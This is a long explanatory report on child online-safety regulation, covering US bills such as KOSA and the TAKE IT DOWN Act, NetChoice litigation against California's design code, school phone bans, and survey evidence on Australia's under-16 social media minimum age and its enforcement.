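The United States had an age rule before social media existed. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. The original proposal protected children up to 16, but Congress settled on 13 after objections from businesses and civil-liberties groups.

COPPA applies to sites aimed at children and to others that have "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. Facebook and Instagram therefore barred under-13s and asked new users for a birth date. A ten-year-old could enter a false one, and the company could say it didn't know. The law gave companies a reason not to check ages too carefully, and 13 became the age at which an American child could join almost any online platform. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced the law against large companies,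 and in 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million over data that YouTube had collected from children. But COPPA regulates data and has no rule on what a feed recommends to a 14-year-old.

The Senate had unanimously passed an update by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *House Republicans gut KOSA as they advance new child safety bill*. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced a more ambitious proposal, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), in February 2022, a few months after Frances Haugen's testimony. KOSA would create an American duty of care, which Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) describes as a duty to take reasonable steps against harms from design features like endless scroll or algorithmic recommendations.

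The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. House leaders never brought it to a vote, partly because some Republicans feared it would lead to censorship, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025. On 29 June 2026 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, under a fast-track procedure. The vote was 267 to 117, 11 more than the two-thirds majority required. The package contains a version of KOSA without the duty of care. Platforms would need only "reasonable policies" on listed harms such as sexual exploitation, threats of violence and drug sales, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The Senate's list also includes eating disorders, depression and anxiety.

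On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved the stronger bill without opposition. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026) reported that the bill had 75 co-sponsors, more than the 60 votes needed to end debate. Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) pointed out that the two chambers still had to settle their differences. In November, nearly five years after the bill was introduced, supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill.

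Opponents of these bills disagree about what is wrong with them. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, told a briefing that the House bill would shield companies in court by relieving them of a duty to design safe products. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the compromise, replied that it is "a floor, not the ceiling", and that states could still pass stronger laws, including ones with a duty of care. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, thought the bill went much too far, because the First Amendment doesn't allow the government to redesign the places where people speak.

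Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected on privacy grounds. He argued that a company liable for what happens to users it knows are minors will want to check everyone's age in advance, with passports, driving licences or face scans. In Techdirt's *kids act* archive, he concedes that the KOSA part of the bill disclaims any requirement to verify ages, but he thinks the rest of the text makes the disclaimer hollow. Britain's experience suggests that he is right about the practical result, since a duty to treat children differently is hard to meet without finding out which users are children.

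Another fear is that an official who considers material about being gay or transgender harmful could press platforms to hide it from the teenagers who most want it. In 2024 the sponsors removed state attorneys general's power to enforce the duty of care and tied the duty more closely to design features. Several gay-rights organisations then dropped their opposition. But the FTC would still enforce the duty, and *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026), from Senator Markey's office, raised the same worry about the agency under Trump.

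### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress acted much faster on a narrower problem. In October 2023 a classmate used AI software to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and spread them on Snapchat. Her family spent months trying to get them removed. In May 2025, nineteen months after the incident, Donald Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which had passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 409 to 2. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

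Sharing non-consensual images does direct harm, and few people defend it. But like the liability that Kenneth Zeran asked for, the law encourages platforms to delete whatever draws a complaint, and it does not penalise people who file false complaints. Supporters answer that a complainant has to sign the request and state in good faith that the image is non-consensual. That requirement will deter some abuse, but it will not stop people who are willing to lie.

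### How NetChoice blocked California's design code

Congress had passed no general law, so states wrote their own. California copied one of its laws from Britain's Children's Code, a set of 15 privacy standards for online services that took full effect in September 2021. That summer Instagram made new accounts private by default for under-16s, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for under-18s, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. The companies introduced several of these changes worldwide, so American children benefited from the code too.

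California's legislature unanimously passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. The act covers online services that children under 18 are likely to use and sets penalties of up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting a million Californian children could therefore bring a penalty of $2.5 billion.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the law took effect. It brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole rather than only its use against one company, and asked for a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law while the case continues. In the United States, a single trial judge can grant such an injunction before anyone has had to obey the law. British courts can't strike down an act of Parliament, so companies there mostly argue over how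 Ofcom applies the law.

The case has gone back and forth ever since:

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Trial court | Whole law blocked |
| August 2024 | Ninth Circuit | Risk assessments stay blocked; most other questions return to the trial judge |
| March 2025 | Trial court | Whole law blocked again |
| March 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Limits on data use and manipulative design stay blocked; most of the rest may take effect |

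The 2024 ruling matters most for laws that regulate feeds. California had required companies to assess whether a product might expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce the risk. The Ninth Circuit held that this probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies form opinions on which lawful speech harms children and then act as the state's censors. Yet risk assessment is the main tool of both the Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) welcomed the decision, but the ACLU of Northern California also stressed in *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* that privacy rules that don't depend on content are often constitutional.

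In 2026 NetChoice lost its argument against the whole law. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) found that NetChoice had not met the test from *Moody v. NetChoice*, which requires a challenger to work out everything a law covers and then show that its unconstitutional uses outweigh its legitimate ones. The court also lifted the block on the age-estimation requirement, because a company can avoid estimating ages by giving every user the privacy protections meant for children.

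Other parts failed because they were vague. The code forbade uses of data that were "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being, and allowed some practices only if they served the "best interests of children". California pointed out that family courts apply the best-interests standard every day. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), the judges answered that a family court considers one child's circumstances, whereas a company would have to decide in advance for millions of children. The best interests of the child is also the first of Britain's 15 standards, and British companies have worked under it since 2021.

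Both sides declared victory. NetChoice counted five of the six provisions it had challenged as still blocked, while EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) called the ruling a rebuke to the association's "overbroad litigation tactics". The ruling made little immediate difference to children in California. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned that the code might remain unenforceable for a while, since the state had agreed to hold off on enforcement during an earlier round of the case. The privacy defaults that British children got in 2021 were still in dispute in California in 2026.

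### After *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

In June 2025 the Supreme Court made laws requiring age checks on pornography sites much easier to defend in court. Texas had required sites with a large share of sexual material to verify that visitors were adults, and a pornography trade group sued. In earlier cases the Court had applied strict scrutiny to such laws, a test that few laws survive and that requires the state to use the least restrictive method that works. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* the Court voted 6–3 to apply a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that minors have no right to see this material, so a state may require proof of age, and the burden on adults is only incidental. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, would have kept the strict test because the law burdens speech that adults have a right to see.

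*Paxton* left open whether a state can require age checks on social media, where most posts are lawful for a 15-year-old to read. The question soon arose over a Mississippi law that requires social media users to verify their ages. That law is far broader than the Texas one (WRVO, *Supreme Court allows Mississippi social media law to go into effect*, 2025). A trial judge had blocked it, but an appeals court lifted the block without giving reasons, and in August 2025 the Supreme Court declined to step in, leaving the law in force. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that result but wrote that the law was "likely unconstitutional".

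State laws now fall into two main groups: those that control who may have an account, and those that allow accounts but restrict "addictive feeds", meaning feeds personalised from a user's past behaviour.

| State | Main rule | Latest major step |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, Ohio | Parent's consent for a minor's account | Trial judges struck the laws down, spring 2025 |
| Mississippi | Age verification; parent's consent for minors | In effect from August 2025 during the lawsuit |
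| Florida | No accounts under 14; parent's consent at 14 and 15 on certain platforms | Appeals court let it take effect during the appeal, November 2025 |
| California | Parent's consent for addictive feeds | Ninth Circuit largely upheld it, September 2025 |
| New York | Parent's consent for addictive feeds and night notifications | Final rules July 2026; in effect 25 January 2027 |

The Florida decision was 2–1, which AEI's *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media* treats as a sign that the law is unsettled. A child's rights online depend partly on which appeals court covers the child's state.

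The feed laws come closest to regulating recommender systems directly. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, sees the California rulings as a guide for other states, though she works for Common Sense Media, which backed the design code in court. New York's law covers services that get at least 20 percent of their user activity from personalised feeds, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026). It makes an unpersonalised feed the default for minors and requires a parent to change it, whereas European law gives users the right to choose another feed. The rules also set standards for establishing age, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. If the law takes effect, it will do so about two and a half years after New York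 passed it in 2024. NetChoice argues in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that parents should make these decisions and that the state should spend its effort on catching criminals.

### School phone bans and parents' pledges

Schools restricted phones much faster than legislatures regulated social media feeds. A school can ban phones on its own premises without proving anything about Instagram's effects, and the ban doesn't force technology companies to change their products or give them much reason to sue. Florida passed the first statewide American law restricting phones in schools in 2023, though it initially covered only lesson time. By the end of 2025, more than 30 states had restrictions by law or policy. England's government issued guidance against phones in schools in February 2024, but most schools had already acted. A survey by the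 Children's Commissioner found that 90 percent of secondary schools and almost all primary schools had restrictions.

School phone bans have shown modest results. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues at the University of Birmingham compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English schools, 20 of which did not allow recreational phone use. Pupils at those 20 schools used their phones for about 40 minutes less during the school day, and social media for about 30 minutes less. Their total use across the week was not detectably lower, and their mental well-being and sleep were no better. Teenagers in the study spent four to six hours a day on their phones, so even a full 40-minute reduction would have cut their use by only 11 to 17 percent. The study did not randomly assign schools to ban phones, and schools with worse problems may have adopted stricter rules, which would hide some benefit.

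Bans have a better record on learning, though not a consistent one. Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy studied 91 schools in four English cities and found that test scores rose by 6 percent of a standard deviation after a ban, and by 14 percent among the weakest pupils. Most of their data predates teenagers' use of Instagram and TikTok, so the gain presumably came from less distraction in general. In a large Florida district, David Figlio and Umut Özek found test scores about one percentile higher in the second year of a ban, along with fewer unexcused absences. Suspensions rose in the first year, especially among Black students. Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied schools across the United States that lock phones in pouches and found an average effect on test scores close to zero. Students' well-being fell at first and later improved.

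Parents have also organised, and an American campaign, Wait Until 8th, asks them to pledge not to give their children smartphones until the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge originally took effect only once ten families in a child's school year had signed. In Britain, Smartphone Free Childhood launched a similar pledge in September 2024, which passed 100,000 signatures during 2025.

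Bursztyn's team found that giving up TikTok or Instagram is harder alone than together with others, and the ten-family rule deals with this problem. But a pledge covers only the families who sign it, and 100,000 signatures is about one for every hundred pupils in British schools.

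## Australia's minimum age of 16

Australia's minimum age applies to every child under 16, whether or not their parents have signed a pledge. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's government introduced the bill on 21 November 2024 and gave the public about a day to comment. Parliament passed it eight days after it was introduced, with the main opposition party's support, and it took effect on 10 December 2025. In Britain, companies' duties towards children took effect more than six years after the government's white paper. Australia's Parliament saved time by leaving the hardest question, how to tell which users are under 16, to the companies and the regulator.

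Researchers have also measured the law's effects unusually well. Two teams questioned the same children shortly before it took effect and again about three months later.

### What the platforms must do

The act requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts, including existing ones, even if a parent consents. The regulator, eSafety, explains in *Early days, early insights* (2026) that neither children who keep an account nor their parents face a penalty. eSafety considers ten services to be covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. If a company disagrees, a court decides. Messaging apps and online games are exempt.

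The maximum fine for a company that broke the law was originally A$49.5 million (about US$35 million), which is about an hour and a half of Meta's revenue.

The act restricts accounts but not viewing. A 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in, but won't get notifications or a feed based on years of viewing history.

### How age checks work and fail

The act lets each company choose its methods of age assurance, as long as it doesn't make government identification the only option. The regulator told companies in advance that asking users their age was not enough by itself.

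*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a study in the medical journal BMJ, asked children who still used the covered platforms which checks they had encountered.

| Method | Aged 12–13 | Aged 14–15 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the user's age | 24% | 39% | Children can lie |
| Estimating age from a selfie | 13% | 27% | Errors are common close to 16 |
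| Asking a parent | 12% | 13% | Some parents help the child get round the rule |
| Photo of an identity document | 5% | 11% | Children can borrow one, and many 16-year-olds have none |
| Bank card details | 1% | 2% | Children can use a parent's card |

Face estimation is least reliable for people close to 16, the age at which the law most depends on it. Suppose the software's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. These invented figures show how many people would pass if the company set the cut-off at 16, or at 18 to be safe.

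| Real age | Pass with a cut-off of 16 | Pass with a cut-off of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 13½ | 5% | 0.1% |
| 15½ | 37% | 5% |
| 16½ | 63% | 16% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 91% |

The higher cut-off keeps out nearly all the 15-year-olds, but it also turns away five in six of the 16-year-olds, who are entitled to an account. A company can use the estimate for people who are clearly older or younger and ask the rest for a document, but this brings back the problems of people borrowing documents or not having them.

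Companies can also infer age from behaviour. Meta uses AI to scan posts, profiles and captions for clues such as birthday parties or school grades, according to *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). This spares most adults an age check, but it will miss children who watch a lot but rarely post.

Meta would prefer "a single reliable age signal" from the phone's operating system or app store. One check would then serve every app, so a child could not switch to one with laxer checks. This would also shift much of the cost and blame from Meta to Apple and Google. It would fail on a tablet that a parent had set up with an adult's details.

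### Accounts before and after

The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 in November and December 2025, and about a quarter of them again in March and April 2026. Its results are based on the 803 who were still under 16. The share with at least one account they had used in the past four weeks fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. About seven in ten of the children who had an account beforehand still had one.

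Most children who still had an account had kept it without much effort. Among them, 50.2 percent said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1 percent said that their account listed an age of 16 or over, and 18.2 percent said that a check had got their age wrong. Only 7.4 percent had used a VPN, and 10.9 percent had help from their parents. *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia*, from the age-check industry's trade body, AVPA, argues that the law remains untested because companies barely switched the checks on. AVPA's members sell age checks, but the regulator's figures largely support this argument.

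The share of children who had used any of the ten platforms, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. This figure overstates the law's failure, because 73.6 percent of the children had used YouTube, which anyone may watch without logging in. Newspapers often quote figures like this as proof that the law failed.

Barnes and colleagues followed 408 adolescents and found much the same. Three months in, 86 percent of those aged 12 to 13 and 89 percent of those aged 14 to 15 had used a covered platform in the past week. Among these users:

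| How they got in | Aged 12–13 | Aged 14–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Own account | 54% | 68% |
| Someone else's account | 29% | 9% |
| Fake account | 15% | 19% |

The BMJ study also tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over. The two groups should be alike in most respects, but the law applies only to the younger one, so a sudden jump in use at 16 would point to the law. The study found no clear jump, but only 87 participants were close enough to 16 to count in the comparison of daily use. The result was compatible with anything from a fall of 92 percentage points to a rise of 83, so it provides almost no evidence either way.

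The simpler before-and-after figures are a little more informative. Daily use of at least one covered platform fell from 77 to 65 percent among those aged 14 to 15, and from 89 to 85 percent among those aged 16 and over, whom the law does not restrict. If daily use would have fallen equally in both groups without the law, the law cut it by about 8 percentage points in the younger group. Each group had 100 to 200 teenagers, so the difference could be due to chance.

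Later evidence is no more encouraging. Stanciuc reports that data published in August showed teenagers' TikTok use falling by one percentage point. In July 2026, researchers from James Cook University and Deakin University surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. Of these, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created one (Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026)). Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. The sample was small and the two groups were different people, so the study could have missed a modest drop.

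### The 4.7 million accounts

In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts belonging to under-16s. The companies count accounts, while the surveys count children who have an account they use, so the announced figure does not necessarily conflict with the surveys, even though Australia has only about 2 million children aged 10 to 15.

The regulator's figures for each platform add up to about 136 active accounts per 100 children before the law and 110 afterwards. For 2 million children, that is a fall of only about half a million accounts, from roughly 2.7 million to 2.2 million. The companies removed far more accounts than children had been actively using, so many of the removed accounts must have been dormant or duplicates, and children replaced some of the others. A child who lost TikTok but kept Snapchat still counts as having an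 account. More than a third of the children with accounts said they had lost at least one because of the law, but only a quarter had none left.

The companies have since removed more accounts. Meta reported in August that it had cut off more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts, and by early December the total had reached 1,536,000, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). About half of Meta's removals came after the surveys described above. Both research teams planned to survey again at the end of 2026, which should show whether the later removals made more difference than the first.

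### Wellbeing and habits after three months

Most children told the regulator that the law had not affected them, and their reported wellbeing hardly changed. This is weak evidence about whether social media harms teenagers, because so few of them had left it. Leaving Facebook improved the emotional state of adults in the 2020 experiment by 0.06 standard deviations. If the 10 percent of Australian children who gave up their accounts gained as much, the average across all children would rise by:

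0.10 × 0.06 = 0.006 standard deviations

A before-and-after survey would need about 100,000 children to detect a change that small. It would also need a comparison group, since the Australian summer holidays and a new school year fell between the two surveys.

Barnes and colleagues suggest that the law could work better for children now under eight, who have no accounts to lose, and that its full effects may not appear for a decade.

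Attitudes changed more than behaviour. The share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 percent, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 percent. Parents also felt less pressure to allow what other parents allow. The American students in Bursztyn's study wanted to leave TikTok and Instagram only if others left too, so children could find later removals easier to accept if they believe fewer of their friends are online.

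Some children also seemed to be switching to other services or hiding their social media use from their parents. Daily use of messaging services rose from 40.5 to 52.3 percent. Small shares of children moved to Pinterest and BeReal, which are not on the regulator's list, and to Reddit and Kick, which are. Among parents whose children had used social media in the past month, the share who did not know about it rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent.

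### Enforcement and the High Court

On 31 March 2026 the regulator, eSafety, published its concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and announced that it was investigating them. According to a statement it made in July, eSafety has to prove that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, so showing that children had accounts is not enough to win a case. It has to examine what steps were available, how well they work, what they cost and which ones the company took. The companies hold much of that information.

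In June the government proposed to double the maximum fine and let the regulator demand evidence such as board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). The regulator could also demand evidence from app stores and age-check firms, which might contradict a platform's account of what it had done, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). A Senate committee backed the bill in August, and the new powers were in force by October. 凤凰网's *澳大利亚准备起诉脸书、TikTok等五大平台，指控其违反未成年人社交媒体禁令* (2026) ("Australia prepares to sue Facebook, TikTok and three other major platforms") reported that the maximum fine is now A$109.2 million, about US$76 million, and that the regulator can summon current and former employees for questioning. The maximum fine equals a little over three hours of Meta's revenue,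 so court orders and bad publicity may worry the company more.

On 19 October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected the regulator to take all five services to the Federal Court. The regulator had not yet filed a case, and no fine had been publicly reported by early December, a year after the law took effect. The companies say they are complying.

The law also faces constitutional challenges. Australia's constitution has no equivalent of the First Amendment, but the High Court has held that it implies a freedom of political communication, which Parliament may limit only in proportion to a legitimate aim. On 3 and 4 November 2026 the court heard challenges from Reddit and from the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group. Reddit's lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media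 ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). The government defended it as a modest measure to reduce harm (Reuters' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026)). Because the law leaves most teenagers online, the government can argue that it silences few of them, and the challengers can argue that it protects few. The court had not published a judgment by early December.

Unlike NetChoice in California, the challengers did not manage to stop the law before it took effect, which is a large part of why Australia has results to study.

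### The comparison with drinking ages

Albanese conceded before the law passed that some children would get around it. He compared it to the drinking age of 18, which teenagers also evade and few Australians want to abolish. An age limit can do good without stopping everyone, and it gives parents a rule to point to. American experience with alcohol supports him. When states raised their drinking age to 21, crashes among the drivers affected typically fell by about 16 percent, though many teenagers kept drinking.

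But staff in a bottle shop can see that a customer is 50, and they check young customers at every purchase. A website has to check or profile adults as well, and one mistake can let a child in for years. Inspectors can also send a teenager into a shop to try to buy alcohol, and penalise the owner soon afterwards if the sale goes through. Australia has set an age limit for social media but has not yet shown that it can punish platforms that ignore it. The evidence of harm is also much stronger for alcohol than for social media.

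More than 140 academics and other specialists signed an open letter against the plan in October 2024, calling a ban too blunt. Critics worry about isolated teenagers who find friends and support online, and a small proportion of children told the regulator they felt less connected. Others object that children need to learn to use social media safely. Renee Jones, whose son was originally a plaintiff in the High Court case, said she was "fiercely afraid" of what social media could do to young people but wanted him to learn to recognise the dangers (ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026)).

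The objection with the most support in the surveys is that children who stay on the platforms can end up less protected. A 13-year-old who claims to be 18 gets an adult's account, without the protections that Instagram gives teenagers, and a child who has lied to get in has a reason not to tell a parent when something goes wrong. The act also does not change the feed that teenagers see when they turn 16. The government has promised further laws on platform design.

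### The countries that followed

Other governments began copying the law before anyone knew whether it worked. Malaysia announced a minimum age of 16 in November 2025, before Australia's took effect. France's National Assembly voted for a limit of 15 in January 2026, and Slovenia and Poland announced plans for the same limit in February. Britain announced a limit of 16 in June, just over a week before the BMJ study came out. Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye were also advancing similar laws by then, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

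These governments could point to public concern, the disputed research on teenage mental health and the number of accounts removed. By then, Australia had shown only that a parliament could pass such a law and that the platforms would not leave the country over it. Governments that act now have better information from the Australian surveys, which suggest that they should specify which checks count as reasonable and give the regulator power from the first day to demand evidence.

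In November 2025, the European Parliament called in a non-binding vote for a minimum age of 16, with parents able to consent from 13. The European Commission has developed an app that lets people prove they are over a set age without giving a platform their name or birth date. The app would address part of the privacy objection, though a child could still borrow an adult's phone.

EU countries such as France can set their own minimum age, but they depend on the European Commission to enforce it against TikTok or Instagram, because the Commission supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act would also limit engagement-based recommendations to children, which Australia's age limit does not restrict.

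## How long the responses took, and why

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook knew Instagram could harm teenagers. Australia's Parliament took eight days to pass its minimum age for social media, but did so more than three years after that report. The American states' lawsuit against Meta grew out of an investigation that followed the same reports (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Australia had a binding rule four years and three months after September 2021, and the United States had one after four years and eleven months.

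The table gives the main cases up to early December 2026. Each lag in brackets runs from the warning and is approximate where only the year is known. The Myanmar warning and the one about "angry" reactions reached Facebook privately or came from its own staff. Britain and the EU share a starting date, as do the United States and Australia, so that their speeds can be compared. However, no legislature was reacting to a single event.

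| Harm and place | Credible warning | Binding rule in force | First enforcement | Measured change for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Facebook, Myanmar | November 2013 | None | None | None |
| Illegal hate speech, Germany | 2015 | January 2018 (2–3 years) | July 2019 (about 4 years) | None |
| Misuse of Facebook data, US | December 2015 | Already in force (2012 order) | July 2019 (3 years 7 months) | None |
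| Sex-trafficking advertisements, US | 2016 | 2018 (about 2 years) | By March 2021 (5 years at most) | None |
| Self-harm and depressing posts in children's feeds, Britain | January 2019 | July 2025 (6 years 6 months) | None on such a feed | None |
| The same, EU | January 2019 | August 2023 (4 years 7 months) | None; preliminary findings November 2026 (7 years 10 months) | None |
| Toxic posts boosted by "angry" reactions, Facebook | 2019 | None | None | September 2020 (under 2 years) |
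| Teenagers' mental health, US | September 2021 | August 2026 (4 years 11 months) | March 2026 (4 years 6 months) | None; main limits due February 2027 |
| The same, Australia | September 2021 | December 2025 (4 years 3 months) | None | Fewer children with accounts, March–April 2026 (about 4½ years) |
| Fake nude images, US | October 2023 | May 2026 for platforms (2 years 7 months) | Not known | Not known |
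| TikTok Lite rewards, EU | April 2024 | Already in force | April 2024 (days) | Rewards suspended, April 2024 (days) |

These lags depend heavily on the starting date. Meta's settlement of August 2026 came eight years and seven months after Mark Zuckerberg cited research, in January 2018, suggesting that passively watching video was bad for people's well-being. It came four years and eleven months after the Wall Street Journal's reports. Someone who wants evidence of cause, and not just a company's internal research, might count from the 2022 publication of the study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges, which makes the lag about four years. Someone who shares Candice Odgers's doubts about the research could say that no credible warning of a large effect has come yet, so the settlement was early.

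### Where the time went

The longest lag is the time until a measured change for users, which only three of the eleven cases have reached. Facebook lost no activity when it stopped rewarding angry reactions, and TikTok gave up a feature that was only days old. Australia's figure counts the accounts children lost, and nobody has shown that those children are better off. Britain's age checks immediately cut traffic to Pornhub, but a different harm had led to the law.

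Lawmaking took most of the time in Britain. In the EU the time is more evenly divided, with four years and seven months before the duties applied, followed by more than three years without a final decision on any major feed.

Even the enforcement dates make the courts look slightly faster than they were, because each penalty is dated from the day a court orders it rather than the day Meta pays. A court has stayed the $942 million youth-safety judgment in New Mexico, according to Meta's latest quarterly report, as described in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026). Meta will pay the guaranteed part of its settlement with the other states in annual instalments over ten years. On 21 October 2026, a judge in a separate New Mexico case that began over privacy ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, which is about five months of its profit and more than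 the whole multistate settlement. Meta intends to appeal, and it may be years before anyone knows how much it will pay.

Later responses were not consistently faster. Germany passed one of the quickest laws in 2017, and the US Congress passed another in 2018. The European Commission took 24 months to fine X after opening its case, 19 months to fine Temu, and 28 months to fine the shopping site AliExpress, whose case it opened in March 2024. The fines did grow, and AliExpress's €550 million fine was a record as of July 2026 (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). The Commission also accepted Temu's compliance plan sooner, five months after the fine (Euronews, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026), compared with seven months for X.

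Having a law already in place does seem to save time. The Commission could act against TikTok Lite within weeks of its launch because the duty to assess new features already applied. Britain's age limit has also moved much faster than its first set of duties towards children.

Acting quickly sometimes made a response less effective. Congress legislated on sex-trafficking advertisements in about two years, and the law scattered the market and made it harder for police to monitor. Australia's Parliament left the details of age checks for later, and about seven in ten children who had accounts kept one. But slower responses were not reliably better. Britain's law took much longer and has yet to produce a measured improvement in children's feeds. The quick responses that succeeded were narrow and cost the companies little.

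### Innovation, self-regulation and the missing regulator

*On moving fast and breaking things.. again* (Napoli and Adi, 2025) blames the failure of social media governance partly on treating innovation as the guiding principle, the limits of self-regulation, and the lack of a dedicated regulator.

Faith in innovation plausibly explains the delay in the United States in the mid-2010s. In 2015, 74 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country, according to *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Facebook was receiving warnings about Myanmar in those years, and Congress had little reason to question the company. Faith in innovation is a poor explanation for the delay after 2021. The enthusiasm had long faded by 2024, when nearly every senator voted for the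 Kids Online Safety Act, but the bill still hasn't become law.

Relying on self-regulation delayed Germany's response by up to two years. The government accepted the companies' promises in 2015 and legislated only after a test in 2017 showed that Facebook and Twitter were not keeping them. This explanation fits Britain poorly. The British government proposed a legal duty of care three months after Ian Russell first spoke publicly about his daughter's death, so it did not spend the next six years waiting for companies to keep their promises.

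The United States lacked a regulator for feeds. The 2012 order gave the Federal Trade Commission authority over Facebook's use of personal data, but no American agency had equivalent authority over how the company ranked posts. A country that sets up a regulator, however, still has to wait for it to acquire staff, methods and powers. Australia had an online safety regulator before it had an age limit, yet a year after the limit took effect no company has been fined, and for most of that year the regulator lacked strong investigative powers. The European Commission also needed years to build the means to investigate feeds.

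### Speech and lobbying

CSIS attributes the American deadlock to disputes over speech. By 2018, 64 percent of Republicans believed that platforms favoured liberal views. The split over Section 230 hardened in 2021, after false claims about vaccines spread and both Twitter and Facebook banned Donald Trump.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act supports this account, because it dealt with images that almost nobody defends and passed almost unanimously. Data privacy counts against the account. Congress has tried for years to pass a general privacy law and has not done so, even though the main disputes have little to do with speech. They are about whether individuals can sue, whether a federal law should override state laws, and whether companies need consent in advance.

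Lobbying is the explanation campaigners prefer, and the sums have grown.

| Who | Where | Period | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | US federal government | 2025 | $26.3 million |
| Eight large technology companies, including Meta | US federal government | 2025 | $71 million |
| Meta | US federal government | January–September 2026 | About $19 million |
| Digital industry | EU | 2021 | €97 million |
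| Digital industry | EU | 2023 | €113 million |
| Digital industry | EU | 2025 | €151 million |

The 2025 American figures come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Issue One, which campaigns for stricter rules on the platforms, counted 89 lobbyists working for Meta that year, about one for every six members of Congress. The 2026 figure is the sum of $7.1 million for the first quarter (Fortune, 2026), nearly $6 million for the second (Issue One, *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*, 2026), and $5.9 million for the third (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). This total is slightly behind Meta's pace in 2025, its record year. The European totals come from Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. Meta accounts for about €10 million a year of the latest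 total, according to Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025).

The Kids Online Safety Act fits this explanation best. The House removed the duty of care, and Issue One reports that Meta tried to amend the Senate version to give the industry immunity from child-safety and privacy claims, which could have ended thousands of lawsuits. The Senate committee still approved a stronger bill than the House's. The Digital Services Act fits much less well. Social Europe's *How Big Tech money skews the European playing-field* reported that technology companies were already spending nearly €100 million a year on lobbying in Brussels while the EU debated the act, far more than any other industry. The act still went from proposal to signature in 22 months.

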